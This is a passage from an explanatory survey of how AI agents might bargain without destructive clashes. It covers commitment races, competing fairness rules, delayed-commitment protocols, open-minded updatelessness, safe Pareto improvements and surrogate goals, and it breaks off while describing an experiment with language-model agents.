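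*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends the rule to other games. If Alice considers F a fair amount for Bob, but he demands D and would get c if the deal failed, she should accept with a probability just below (F − c) / (D − c). In Samin's version of Chicken, a fair result is worth 2 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100 to each. A driver whose opponent refuses to swerve can give in about 97 per cent of the time, because even a 3 per cent chance of a crash makes refusing worse for the opponent, on average, than the fair result.

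The rule requires few refusals when a collapse would hurt the other side badly, but each refusal then does severe harm to both sides. Alice also has to know how bad it would be for Bob to get no deal. If he would still get 40 units without one, she has to refuse his claim of 60 half the time. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, Samin advises against giving in at all.

The rule can make deals fail even when nobody is trying to exploit anybody. Suppose Bob honestly believes that a fair split is 60 for him and 40 for Alice, while she believes it is 50 each. She refuses his offer about one time in six. He refuses hers about one time in five, because he thinks she is claiming 50 when she deserves 40. Refusals are rarer when the difference is smaller. If Bob thinks 52 is his fair share, Alice refuses his claim about 4 per cent of the time. In the data centre example, where Alice follows Nash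 and Bob follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, she would refuse his proposal a quarter of the time and he would refuse hers a third of the time, which is a high risk if failure means war.

AIs could lower the odds of further refusals by adjusting their ideas of fairness after each one. Samin considers this sensible for human children learning to play together, but not for strangers with alien values, who could exploit it. One reader worried that without such adjustment, disagreements about complicated real bargains might destroy almost as much value as never giving in would.

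Second offers cause another problem. If Alice refuses a claim of 90 four times in nine but then accepts an even split, Bob averages about 72 by claiming 90 first. She can prevent this by making every refusal final, but then she also loses deals in which he returns with a better offer because he has learned something new. She may not be able to tell whether he has learned something or planned the second offer from the start.

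The rule also enforces whatever standard of fairness an AI uses. If Alice thought 70 for herself was fair, she would refuse an even split two times in five. Bob would then have to give her 70 or accept frequent failures, just as if she had made an ordinary greedy demand.

### Conceding step by step

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) earlier proposed a scheme in which AIs that disagree about what is fair can still settle on a somewhat worse deal instead of none. Each AI lists the deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is worse for the AI that made the list, but also slightly worse for the other. In Yudkowsky's example, the list starts with 100 points for each AI, followed by 98 for the AI that made the list and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The AIs take the best deal that both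 lists allow. If there is no such deal, each gets what it would have got without one.

Suppose again that Alice thinks 50 each is fair, and Bob thinks 60 for him and 40 for her is fair. As in Yudkowsky's list, each gives up two units of their own for every one they take away from the other. They go down their lists until they meet at 30 for Alice and 40 for Bob, which wastes 30 units. If each instead gives up ten units for every one they take away, they meet at about 38.9 for Alice and 48.9 for Bob, which wastes about 12. In both cases, Bob gets less than the 50 he could have had by accepting Alice's standard, so he has no reason to invent a standard more favorable to himself.

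The harsher version wastes more on average than random refusal, which wastes between 17 and 20 units in this case. But it guarantees both AIs something, which could matter a lot when the alternative is a war. The harsher version requires a way to give up value in small amounts, for example by leaving some machines idle.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the penalty. Each AI would then get the share that the other considers fair for it, here 40 for Alice and 50 for Bob. In the data centre, Alice would get 66.7 points and Bob 50, leaving about 17 machines idle. This is the most that Stastny and colleagues' limit allows.

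The weakness is that Bob gets 50 whether he claims 50, 60 or 90, while Alice's share falls from 50 to 40 to 10. If he thinks even a few AIs would accept a claim of 90, he should claim it from everybody. Yudkowsky replied that the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh what a player can gain from such AIs by making a greedy claim. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later put his scheme into a more general mathematical form, in which each player has a set of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited.

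### Would the other side go along?

DiGiovanni objected that random refusal deters Bob only if he responds to Alice's policy. Samin replies that Bob had no good reason to lock in an unfair demand, since it would earn him slightly less than a fair one.

The two sides returned to this argument in comments on *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. The agenda's author replied that Samin was judging Bob's commitment with hindsight, and that the commitment makes no sense if Bob knows Alice's policy, but that he may have expected her to follow a different one when he made it.

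Even a few pushovers can make it worthwhile for Bob to demand 70 rather than settle for 50. Suppose he thinks that one AI in five would always accept a demand for 70, while the rest would accept with a probability just below 5/7. Demanding 70 then gets him about 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 on average, which is better than a sure 50. To deter him, the others would have to accept less than 64 per cent of the time instead of 71. If he thinks more than five in seven are pushovers, he would demand 70 even if all the others always refused. How often Alice must refuse to deter Bob therefore depends on his beliefs about every AI he might meet, and she may not know them.

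A reader of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* suggested that Bob might simulate Alice's code and see that she would refuse a high demand, or learn from experience that most AIs accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important. But if Alice sees that Bob has already committed to a high demand, she has a reason to make a compatible one. And if she thinks some AIs are committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with everyone is risky for her too.

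This symmetry might still break in favour of fair demands. One commenter on Samin's post suggested that the potential victims of threats could cooperate with each other, but also thought that other factors might favour those who threaten.

A different objection, from DiGiovanni, is that an AI may prefer to opt out of the stepwise scheme. Suppose Bob is confident that Alice would back down if a damaging conflict were possible, and he doesn't much mind conflict. If he joins the scheme, Alice knows there will be no such conflict, so she has less reason to back down and may start from a higher claim. If staying out gives him an 80 per cent chance of 70 and otherwise nothing, he averages 56. If he joins and she starts from an even split, he can get no more than 50.

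Alice could fix this by promising to claim no more if Bob joins than she would if he stayed out. He would then get 70 as often as before, and at least something in the other cases. But to believe her, he has to know what she would have claimed if he had stayed out, a situation that never occurs once he joins. DiGiovanni expects this promise to be harder to verify than most. What Alice concludes about Bob from his choice to join or not also matters.

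### Choosing the rule, and what happens without a deal

The case for a symmetric standard is strongest when the two AIs are in symmetric positions. Every impartial rule then gives the same result, so Alice and Bob can each work it out without communicating, and other AIs are likely to accept it too.

In an asymmetric problem like the data centre, several impartial rules remain, and people can easily think their own is the obvious choice. Neither Nash's product nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution depends on how we scale each side's utility, but a reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post called Nash's product the natural meeting point and the only reasonable rule with that property.

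Alice and Bob could try to agree on a rule first, but Alice would argue for Nash's and Bob for Kalai and Smorodinsky's, because each gets more under that rule. Torges describes this as a series of incompatibility problems that goes "all the way down", since the AIs also need to agree on how to choose a rule, then on how to choose that method, and so on. A coin toss between the two rules would give Alice 83.3 points and Bob 58.3 on average and waste nothing. But Bob could say that the egalitarian standard should be in the draw too, and Alice could respond by adding the utilitarian one.

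Torges has some hope that advanced AIs would reason together about which axioms are correct, or at least acceptable to both. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to do this. Developers could also train many AIs on one standard before anyone knows whom it will favour. DiGiovanni is less enthusiastic about searching for a more attractive symmetric rule, and thinks it is more important to deal with AIs that have an incentive to reject every symmetric bargain.

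Even if both AIs accepted the same rule, they could disagree about the facts they put into it. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, Alice would get half the machines instead of a third if she could convince Bob that she can use all 100. They could also disagree about the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. It appears in both formulas and has been (0, 0) so far, but small changes to it have large effects on what counts as fair.

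| What happens without a deal | Nash (Alice, Bob) | Kalai-Smorodinsky (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 100, 50 | 66.7, 66.7 |
| Bob rents other machines worth 40 points to him | 60, 70 | 54.5, 72.7 |
| Bob does damage that costs Alice 50 points | 75, 62.5 | 57.1, 71.4 |

In DiGiovanni's 2026 model, each AI chooses its own fallback, so it can increase its "fair" share by finding itself a better alternative or by preparing to hurt the other side. Alice might agree to count the rented machines but not the damage, because rewarding threats would encourage more threats. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal also rules out giving in to blackmail, and it uses a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game as the fallback.

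To apply such a rule, the AIs have to tell threats apart from things Bob would do anyway. A commenter on Samin's post gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. This doesn't count as a threat, because repossession is in the bank's interest once the payments stop. Bob could similarly claim that the action that would hurt Alice is his best plan if they don't share the data centre. If she doesn't believe him, she uses (0, 0) as the disagreement point and demands 100 points, while he includes the damage and demands 62.5. Their demands are then incompatible even though both follow Nash's solution.

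## Can norms about when and how to commit slow the race?

Alice and Bob could agree on how to bargain even if they never agree on who deserves what. For example, they could accept that neither should lock in a demand until the other has had time to read it. Kokotajlo calls the race a collective action problem, since waiting would be better for the agents as a group but not for each one individually. People often use norms to deal with such problems.

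### What holds a norm in place

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's analysis of social norms. In her account, members of a group prefer to follow such a rule as long as they believe that enough others will follow it and that others think they ought to. Someone who loses these beliefs goes back to pursuing her own interest.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, can each wait or race to commit. If both wait, they get 50 each. If only one races, it locks in 70 and the other gets 30. If both race, both get 0. An AI therefore does better by racing if the other waits. Now suppose there is a norm against racing, whose followers treat an early demand as void and insist on 50. An AI gets 0 if it races against a follower and 50 if it waits, so each AI does best to follow the norm if the other does. But a follower that meets a racer gets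 0, when it could have had 30 by giving in.

How many AIs must follow the norm for it to work depends on what the other AIs do. If the others give in to early demands, racing is worth less than a guaranteed 50 once more than two in seven AIs follow the norm. If the others race, following the norm is better than always settling for 30 only when more than six in ten AIs follow it.

Conventions are easier to maintain than a norm against racing. In David Lewis's analysis, which *David Lewis On Convention* (2020) summarises and then disputes, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that rests on preferences and expectations and has a possible alternative. Driving on the left is an example. A driver who expects everyone else to keep left has no wish to keep right, so the convention needs no enforcement. A norm against racing needs some form of punishment, because an AI that expects everyone else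 to wait has an incentive to race.

Lewis also required a convention to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone knows, and so on. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, Binmore (2008) objects that on the standard formal account almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. Two AIs that can read each other's code might get closer to common knowledge than people do.

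Developers could presumably train AIs to have the conditional preference, and inspection could support the expectations. Punishment looks harder to arrange. People punish each other through gossip, resentment and courts, but two AIs may bargain only once, over something enormous, with nobody watching. Then only the other party can punish a breach, and it does so by giving up a deal.

A norm can also be stable without being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. "Whoever commits first gets the larger share" would work as a norm among AIs, because it would prevent clashes whenever they could tell who committed first. But it would also give them a strong reason to race.

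### A compulsory delay before commitments bind

A protocol called *Boomerang* makes every commitment provisional for a fixed time. It is as if a driver in the game of Chicken threw her steering wheel out of the window and it flew back, giving her one last chance to catch it and swerve.

The AIs need a shared place to make commitments, such as the Ethereum network (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) or a powerful international body. This place has to establish when each commitment was published, and committing there has to be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere.

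Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice publishes a demand for 70 one second after the start, and Bob publishes the same demand a second later, before he has heard of hers. Without a delay, both would get nothing. With it, the bargain goes like this:

1. Alice's demand will bind at 1:01 and Bob's at 1:02. Neither can shorten the wait, because they would then race to end it.
2. Before its deadline, each AI submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its demand. The seal is a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can read but anybody can later check against the original. Each AI mixes in some random text so that the other can't break the seal by trying out likely decisions.
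3. Only the AI with the later deadline may make its decision depend on the other's. Bob submits "if Alice keeps her demand, I withdraw mine", and Alice submits "I keep mine".
4. After the deadlines, both open their decisions. Alice's demand binds, Bob's lapses, and he takes the remaining 30.

Bob has good reason to submit that decision. If Alice keeps her demand, submitting it gets him 30 instead of nothing, and if she withdraws, he still has his 70. He could have committed from the start to give way if he came second, but in complicated bargains he would first have to foresee everything others might commit to. The delay lets him see what they have committed to and check whether it clashes with his own plans.

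The delay creates new races, though. An AI could reveal its decision early to make the other give way. The protocol deters this by letting anyone who knows a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, so an opponent who sees the decision will probably cancel it. An AI could also submit its sealed decision immediately to signal that it doesn't mean to withdraw. The suggested fix is to accept sealed decisions only after part of the delay has passed.

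The race to publish first remains, and the protocol isn't designed to remove it. Alice gets 40 more units than Bob for being a second faster. AIs may even have more reason to publish a high demand immediately, because whoever publishes second now gets 30 units instead of risking a collapse.

An AI that wins such a race has hardly thought about its demand, so a fourth rule lets the parties improve on the result. In *Boomerang*'s example, the driver who goes straight gains 10 points, and the one who swerves hits a shrubbery and loses 20. After 37 seconds, Bob realises that both could stop. He offers to declare Alice the tougher driver and give her one point, which would leave her with 11 and him with −1. But his promise becomes binding later than her decision, so she would have to withdraw first and trust him. The fourth rule allows Bob to let her decision depend on his. But she can turn down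 his offer and hold out for a better one, possibly until no time is left to make it. The protocol may therefore need a cutoff that makes clear which offer is the last.

One commenter thought Alice would gain by committing outside the protocol, because a commitment she can't revoke is stronger than one Bob might talk her out of. Another replied that she loses nothing by using the protocol, since her demand binds before Bob has to make his final choice. This is right as long as both AIs use it. But if Bob makes an irrevocable demand for 70 outside the protocol after 20 seconds and shows it to Alice, her own demand is still provisional, so her best reply is to withdraw it and take 30. AIs that follow the delay are therefore vulnerable to any that don't.

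*Boomerang* concedes that keeping everyone on one mechanism would take an extraordinary amount of cooperation. If most AIs already used it, others would have a reason to join, and participants could penalise commitments made elsewhere. But punishment also hurts whoever carries it out, and each participant would rather leave it to the others. Some breaches are also hard to recognise. A contract in computer code is easy to spot, but an AI that stakes its reputation on a demand may leave no evidence as clear.

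An AI could even cheat within the protocol by announcing its decision and having a reliable intermediary seal and submit it. Others would believe the announcement but wouldn't know the random text needed to cancel the commitment. Or an AI could insist on its demand despite coming second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making all AIs anonymous would prevent that, but they would lose their good reputations too.

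Timing also affects whether AIs adopt the protocol. An AI that already has a large advantage will oppose it, while AIs that don't know whether they will be ahead or behind have more reason to accept it.

### What one would have agreed to without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls argued that the most just structure for a society is the one people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would occupy. AIs could follow a similar norm and honour only the commitments they would have made without knowing who they were or what they valued. Behind such a veil, Alice would not know which party she was, and a clash is worth 0 to both, so she would not want a rule that leads to clashes.

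She might still accept an unequal split. An orderly division of 70 and 30 gives her 50 on average, the same as an even one. She prefers the even split only if each extra unit matters less to her than the last.

An agent behind the veil can even prefer aggressive commitments. Suppose it has an equal chance of being strong or weak. One rule gives each side 50. Another lets the strong side lock in 90 and leaves the weak side 10, but one time in five the weak side resists and both get nothing. The aggressive rule gives the agent an average of only 40. But if the agent values its share by the square of its size, so that each extra unit matters more than the last, the even split is worth 2,500 to it and the aggressive rule is worth 0.8 × (8,100 + 100) / 2 = 3,280. An agent with such unusual values would choose the aggressive rule, even though it leads to more conflict.

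Even if the strong gain more than the weak lose, aggression is the better outcome only for someone who adds up every agent's satisfaction on a single scale. An AI that cares about human happiness has no obvious reason to give most of its resources to an agent whose satisfaction grows exponentially with the number of paperclips.

It is also unclear how to reason behind the veil. An agent that sets aside its identity, values and evidence still needs starting probabilities. If five sets of these seem equally natural and each slightly favours someone, Alice can commit early to the set that suits her, and the race begins again over which starting probabilities to use.

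Once an AI knows it is the strong party, it gains by breaking the norm. Others can't check whether it did the thought experiment, only whether its demand fits a rule they have already agreed follows from the veil. In practice, the norm therefore depends on settling that rule beforehand.

Uncertainty about AI may put people behind a real veil of ignorance rather than an imagined one. *The singularity is a veil of ignorance* argues that the more change we expect from AI, the less we can predict our future position from our present one. If the parties really don't know who will come out ahead, each can accept a fair rule out of self-interest, but they have to agree to it before they find out.

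### Revising a commitment when a new idea turns up

An AI that commits early may also have failed to think of something. Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish this from uncertainty in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Someone who has never heard of a rule in a board game has no opinion about how likely it is. An AI in a bargain might overlook another standard of fairness, which could have been the problem with Kokotajlo's two AGIs.

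An updateless agent normally sticks to its original policy, but an open-minded one makes an exception when it thinks of a new possibility. It estimates what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then switches to the policy that would have been best given those probabilities. A closed-minded agent keeps its original policy even after thinking of a new possibility.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that foresees her policy perfectly and chooses its best reply. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves and it doesn't, and −10 in a crash. She commits to driving on no matter what, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. When it drives straight at her instead, she considers for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and never swerve.

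Alice crashes if she is closed-minded. If she is open-minded, she works out which policy she should have chosen at the start. Let p be the probability she should have given to the predictor being crazy. If she always drives on, she loses 10p on average, because she crashes into every crazy predictor and the others swerve. If she swerves whenever the predictor drives on, she loses 1. She therefore swerves if p is above one in ten.

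This norm makes hasty commitments less dangerous, though it doesn't postpone them. An AI can commit early and keep thinking, because it can still act on possibilities it hadn't thought of when it committed. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also argues for this kind of updatelessness.

The drawback is that a sane predictor can exploit Alice by driving at her so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves, which gets her −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into the predictors that really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both unexploitable and the best by the agent's revised starting probabilities, and they prefer the exploitable version.

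One complaint is that an agent gives up value by revoking a commitment. The reply in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* is that the agent does what would have been best by the probabilities it now thinks it should have had. This is a good defence of Alice's rationality, but Bob can still choose which ideas to introduce to her.

Bob may also be unable to tell whether Alice has revised her beliefs honestly or as a pretext. If Alice treats sane and crazy predictors as equally likely, she swerves, but if she considers how evolution would have shaped such opponents, she might put the probability of a crazy one far below one in ten. Some economists and philosophers have proposed that a new idea should leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. *Belief revision for growing awareness* argues that rationality doesn't always require this, and that there is no general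 way to say which revision is the most conservative.

Macé and colleagues list reasons an agent might want to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take more computation, or lead the agent to beliefs and preferences that it doesn't endorse now. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The same advantage drives the race. Developers who want open-minded AIs would therefore have to make them open-minded early, before they bind themselves to a fixed plan that they won't reconsider.

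### Refusing to yield to a pre-emptive commitment

All these norms need a way to deal with an AI that ignores them, and the obvious one is to refuse its demand. If enough AIs won't yield to commitments made to pre-empt them, nobody gains by making such a commitment.

But if Alice refuses, she loses the 30 units that Bob's demand leaves her, so she has to commit to refusing beforehand. Kokotajlo points out that this puts her in the race too, because agents have a reason to be first with commitments that protect them as well as those that exploit others.

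Kokotajlo suggests giving an otherwise ordinary agent a nearly absolute rule against being exploited. The agent would check every plan with a learned test for exploitation. An opponent might search for a demand that exploits the agent but that the test does not flag, so he would have the agent count any demand found that way as exploitation. The agent could improve the test over time, but it would have to apply the test to its own reasoning about such changes, so that nobody could persuade it to add a loophole. If the test were too broad, the agent could reject good deals.

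If many agents had such defences, bullying would mostly lead to fights. Kokotajlo thinks this gives agents that understand the race a reason to stop being pure consequentialists. But these defences, like Yudkowsky's policy of random refusal, deter only bullies that take them into account. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent that never gives in can still get hurt, even if nobody profits from hurting it.

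Alice also has to decide which commitments count as pre-emptive. Bob might have committed to 70 to make her give in, because he thinks it is fair, or because he hadn't heard of her claim. A public record could show when he committed, but not why. If she excuses AIs that committed in ignorance, she rewards them for staying ignorant. The simple solution proposed for superintelligences failed for the same reason. But if she excuses nobody, she may fight an AI that was trying to be fair.

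DiGiovanni warns against predicting that an AI would "want to punish" an unfair commitment without explaining what it expects to gain. In the simple model of waiting and racing, Alice does better on average by refusing demands above 50 if more than six in ten AIs would demand 50 because they expect her to refuse more. If fewer would, she does better to give in every time.

Third parties sometimes enforce norms on a victim's behalf. Kokotajlo notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries, because governments suppress it. A norm against pre-emption would be much easier to maintain if a third party could punish racers without losing its own share of the deal, but two AIs bargaining alone have no such party.

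### Cautious first steps and lessons from history

Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI's first change to itself should be modest. The AI would keep learning about the world and the theory of bargaining, but would put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do or have already committed to until it had found a bargaining method with good properties. This way, it could become wiser with less risk of giving in to those agents.

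An AI that looks at the other side's commitments too soon may be offered less, so it has its own reason to follow this norm even if nobody would punish it for looking. But outsiders may find it hard to tell which thoughts an AI has avoided, and the AI might imagine its counterpart by accident. The norm also doesn't settle what happens afterwards, since Alice and Bob could both study bargaining for years and still have to guess what the other will demand. Their studies would at least make it less likely that they clash because one had never heard of the other's standard of fairness.

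DiGiovanni describes other partial commitments that an AI could make early while leaving its full bargaining program for later. It could leave the remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. A model specification, which sets out how an AI should behave, could also include strong norms of impartiality. If outsiders can audit the specification, they can check the AI's conduct against it, which the other norms mostly don't allow.

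Kokotajlo suggests looking to history for the content of such norms. In some cultures, anyone could swear a binding oath and would lose a lot of status by breaking it. The historical record also shows how well different ideas of fairness helped people with different interests, including people from different cultures, get along without encouraging exploiters.

He has a personal reason to be wary of clever new commitments. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He thinks people handle commitments badly, but well enough for society to function, and he expects AIs to do better.

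A critic replied that AIs that learn from people may copy their mistakes. People give in even to empty threats, and governments fairly often negotiate with terrorists. Future threats may also be unlike anything in human experience. Kokotajlo shared that last worry, which limits how much AIs can learn from a historical record about bargains that only AIs can make.

### Agreements that can't wait

A general rule of delay would also prevent some good agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that insurance works only while nobody knows whose house will burn down. Similarly, some deals about a possible intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress, work only while nobody knows who will benefit from it.

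Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that each values resources by their order of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agreed to share equally, each would get 5,000, fifty times as much.

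The gain from a deal shrinks as the odds shift towards one side. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the stronger side would still take an even split, because it values its gamble at about 4,000 guaranteed units. Above about 92 per cent, it would refuse an even split and hold out for more. Once both sides know who has won, the winner has nothing to gain from sharing, so if the powers wait until they are wiser, it may be too late to agree.

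Forethought isn't sure that such deals would hold. A side that became confident of winning would have a strong reason to break its promise, and the AI systems that might enforce the deal would be untested. People may also sign agreements that are foolish even given what they know at the time, and realize this only later. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little.

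Forethought's suggested safeguards include a cap on the share of their future resources that people can stake, perhaps 10 per cent, and a clause that lets a future AI the parties agree on cancel a deal it judges badly conceived. The parties could also set an expiry date, but then they might race for a strong position before they renegotiate.

A norm could allow such deals by restricting one-sided demands but not joint agreements. When both sides freely accept a deal, neither has used a commitment to force the other to agree. The distinction isn't always clear, because two AIs that agree early may be pre-empting a third. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* raises a related question about when to make cooperative commitments, since an early decision can remove a later chance to use one (a "lock-out").

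Even a short compulsory delay could ruin an agreement of this kind. If the United States and China agreed to share equally but could withdraw during a trial period, a side that learned it was almost certain to win would back out, like an insurer allowed to cancel a policy after seeing the house catch fire. Any delay would have to be short compared with the time it takes for the odds of winning to change, and they might change very fast during an intelligence explosion.

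## Which built-in commitments make a clash of demands less costly?

Even with focal points, standards of fairness and norms, Alice and Bob may end up with incompatible demands. Their losses then depend on what their programs do after the clash. If someone has prepared for it, the clash might end in a mediocre deal or a simulated war instead of a real war. Most such preparations are conditional commitments that build on an older idea about programs that can read each other.

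### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Such programs can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 1. If both players submit the instruction "if the other instruction is the same as this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect", both cooperate and get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 2. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium, known as a program equilibrium.

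The same trick can enforce a division of Alice and Bob's 100 units, but it doesn't determine which one. Under a version of the folk theorem, such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the 100-unit game, each AI can guarantee itself 30, so all three efficient splits qualify. If Alice submits a program that enforces 70 for her and 30 for Bob, and Bob submits one that enforces 50 each, the programs don't match and both carry out their penalties.

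*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how two AI assistants can fail to schedule a meeting even when their programs can read each other perfectly. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. An assistant could use a flexible program that asks for its own principal's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on the other principal's favourite. If each assistant thinks the other is likely enough to use this flexible program, each does best to always insist on its own principal's favourite, so no meeting takes place.

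### Improving a clash without settling who gets what

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) gets around this disagreement. It is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, suppose Alice and Bob make the same demands they would have made anyway, but arrange for a clash to leave each with 10 units instead of 0. Both gain if their demands clash, and nothing changes if they are compatible. Neither has to know how likely a clash is or accept the other's idea of a fair split.

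An ordinary compromise doesn't have this advantage. Suppose each AI thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to demand 30. Each then expects 56 units on average from demanding 70, so it turns down both an even split and a coin toss between 70 and 30, which would each give it 50 on average. A less confident AI might also turn them down, because admitting doubt would weaken its position.

An SPI that leaves demands unchanged also avoids two ways in which an attempt to reduce conflict can backfire, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out. If it raised an AI's demands, clashes would become more likely, and if it lowered them, the AI would be easier to exploit. (The prospect of a milder clash might still tempt an AI to demand more, which matters for whether the other side would agree.)

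Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that discover oil in the desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send troops to claim the desert. If both claim it, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The parliaments trust their commissions' judgment more than their own, and can't say how likely war is.

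The parliaments can still improve matters by jointly instructing the commissions to raise no army and to send only their leaders to claim the desert. They also have the commissions treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3, for example by docking the commissioners' pay. The commissions now face the same choice and payoffs as before, so they should make the same claims. But when both claim the desert, the real result is a diplomatic dispute worth 1 to each country. Each instruction has to depend on the other country giving the same one, because a country that sent only its leader against an army would lose 5.

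This argument assumes, first, that players never choose a strictly dominated action (one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does) and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, it assumes that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale used to measure payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak, since they don't specify how anyone will play a particular game. Research on focal points makes the second assumption seem less secure. Most of Schelling's players chose heads over tails, and only the name made heads stand out. If renaming an action changes which outcome stands out, players might clash in the new game when they would have agreed in the old one. Keeping the old names would presumably reduce this risk.

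### Surrogate goals give threats a harmless target

A clash is especially harmful when one side carries out a threat to hurt the other. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal given to an agent so that others threaten this goal instead of what the agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, named it.

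In Baumann's example, Alice fears threats such as "give me money or I'll kill you". She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes a useless sphere rather than killing her.

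Bob chooses which threat to make, so a threat against Alice's surrogate goal has to suit him at least as well as one against her real interests. Suppose he demands 40 units from Alice and threatens to damage her data centre if she refuses. In an attack, he would lose 10 units and she would lose 100, and she gives in half the time. On average, he gains 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 units, while she loses 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70. Now suppose she has a surrogate goal of preventing him from wasting 10 units of his own, and he threatens to waste them instead. If she still gives in half the time, he still gains 15 on average, but her average loss falls to 0.5 × 40 = 20.

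But if Alice remembers that the waste doesn't hurt her and gives in only 40 per cent of the time, Bob averages 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10, so he does better to go back to threatening the data centre. She therefore has to respond to the harmless surrogate threat as if it were the harmful one. Even then, he is indifferent between the two threats and might choose the harmful one. If he loses only 9 units by carrying out the surrogate threat, he averages 15.5 and has a reason to prefer it.

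The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy like this concession-equivalent. The target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would be slightly worse for the threatener. A larger difference could compensate a threatener who isn't sure that the target cares about the surrogate. This version requires an AI to change only how it responds to threats, not all its preferences.

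A surrogate goal can also be too attractive to threateners. If platinum spheres were much cheaper to make than attacks on data centres, Alice would attract more threats and lose more resources. If the spheres were much more expensive, Bob would go back to the original threat, or punish her for trying to make threats harder. Baumann therefore wants the change to be as neutral for threateners as possible. This is difficult because the cost of a threat varies between threateners and over time, for example with advances in mining. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that private information adds to the difficulty, since one side may not know how attractive each threat is to the other.

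The surrogate goal also shouldn't affect an AI's other decisions when nobody is making threats. A goal about something as rare as a large platinum sphere rarely affects them, and an AI could care about the sphere only when someone makes it as a threat. The AI would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite hard. A single action also shouldn't be able to threaten both the surrogate goal and the original one. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate for Alice's own survival, because a threat to kill her would cover both. Bob might still combine two separate threats to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate that can get worse without limit, such as a sphere of any size, so that Bob can increase the pressure by making the sphere bigger instead.

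Alice has to convince Bob that she cares about the sphere, or he won't threaten it. Once she does care, though, she has a reason to hide that from him. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. AIs could also have surrogate goals from the start, and other AIs might be able to verify them by running faithful simulations.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build a surrogate goal into agents that run on language models. The agents were supposed to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally expensive threat against their user. For example, a rival could threaten to burn $100 instead of threatening to spend $100 on negative advertising.

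One method simply explained the surrogate goal in the prompt. Another trained the model to give the same responses to money-burning threats as it had given to ordinary ones. A third split the task into three separate prompts:

1. Decide whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
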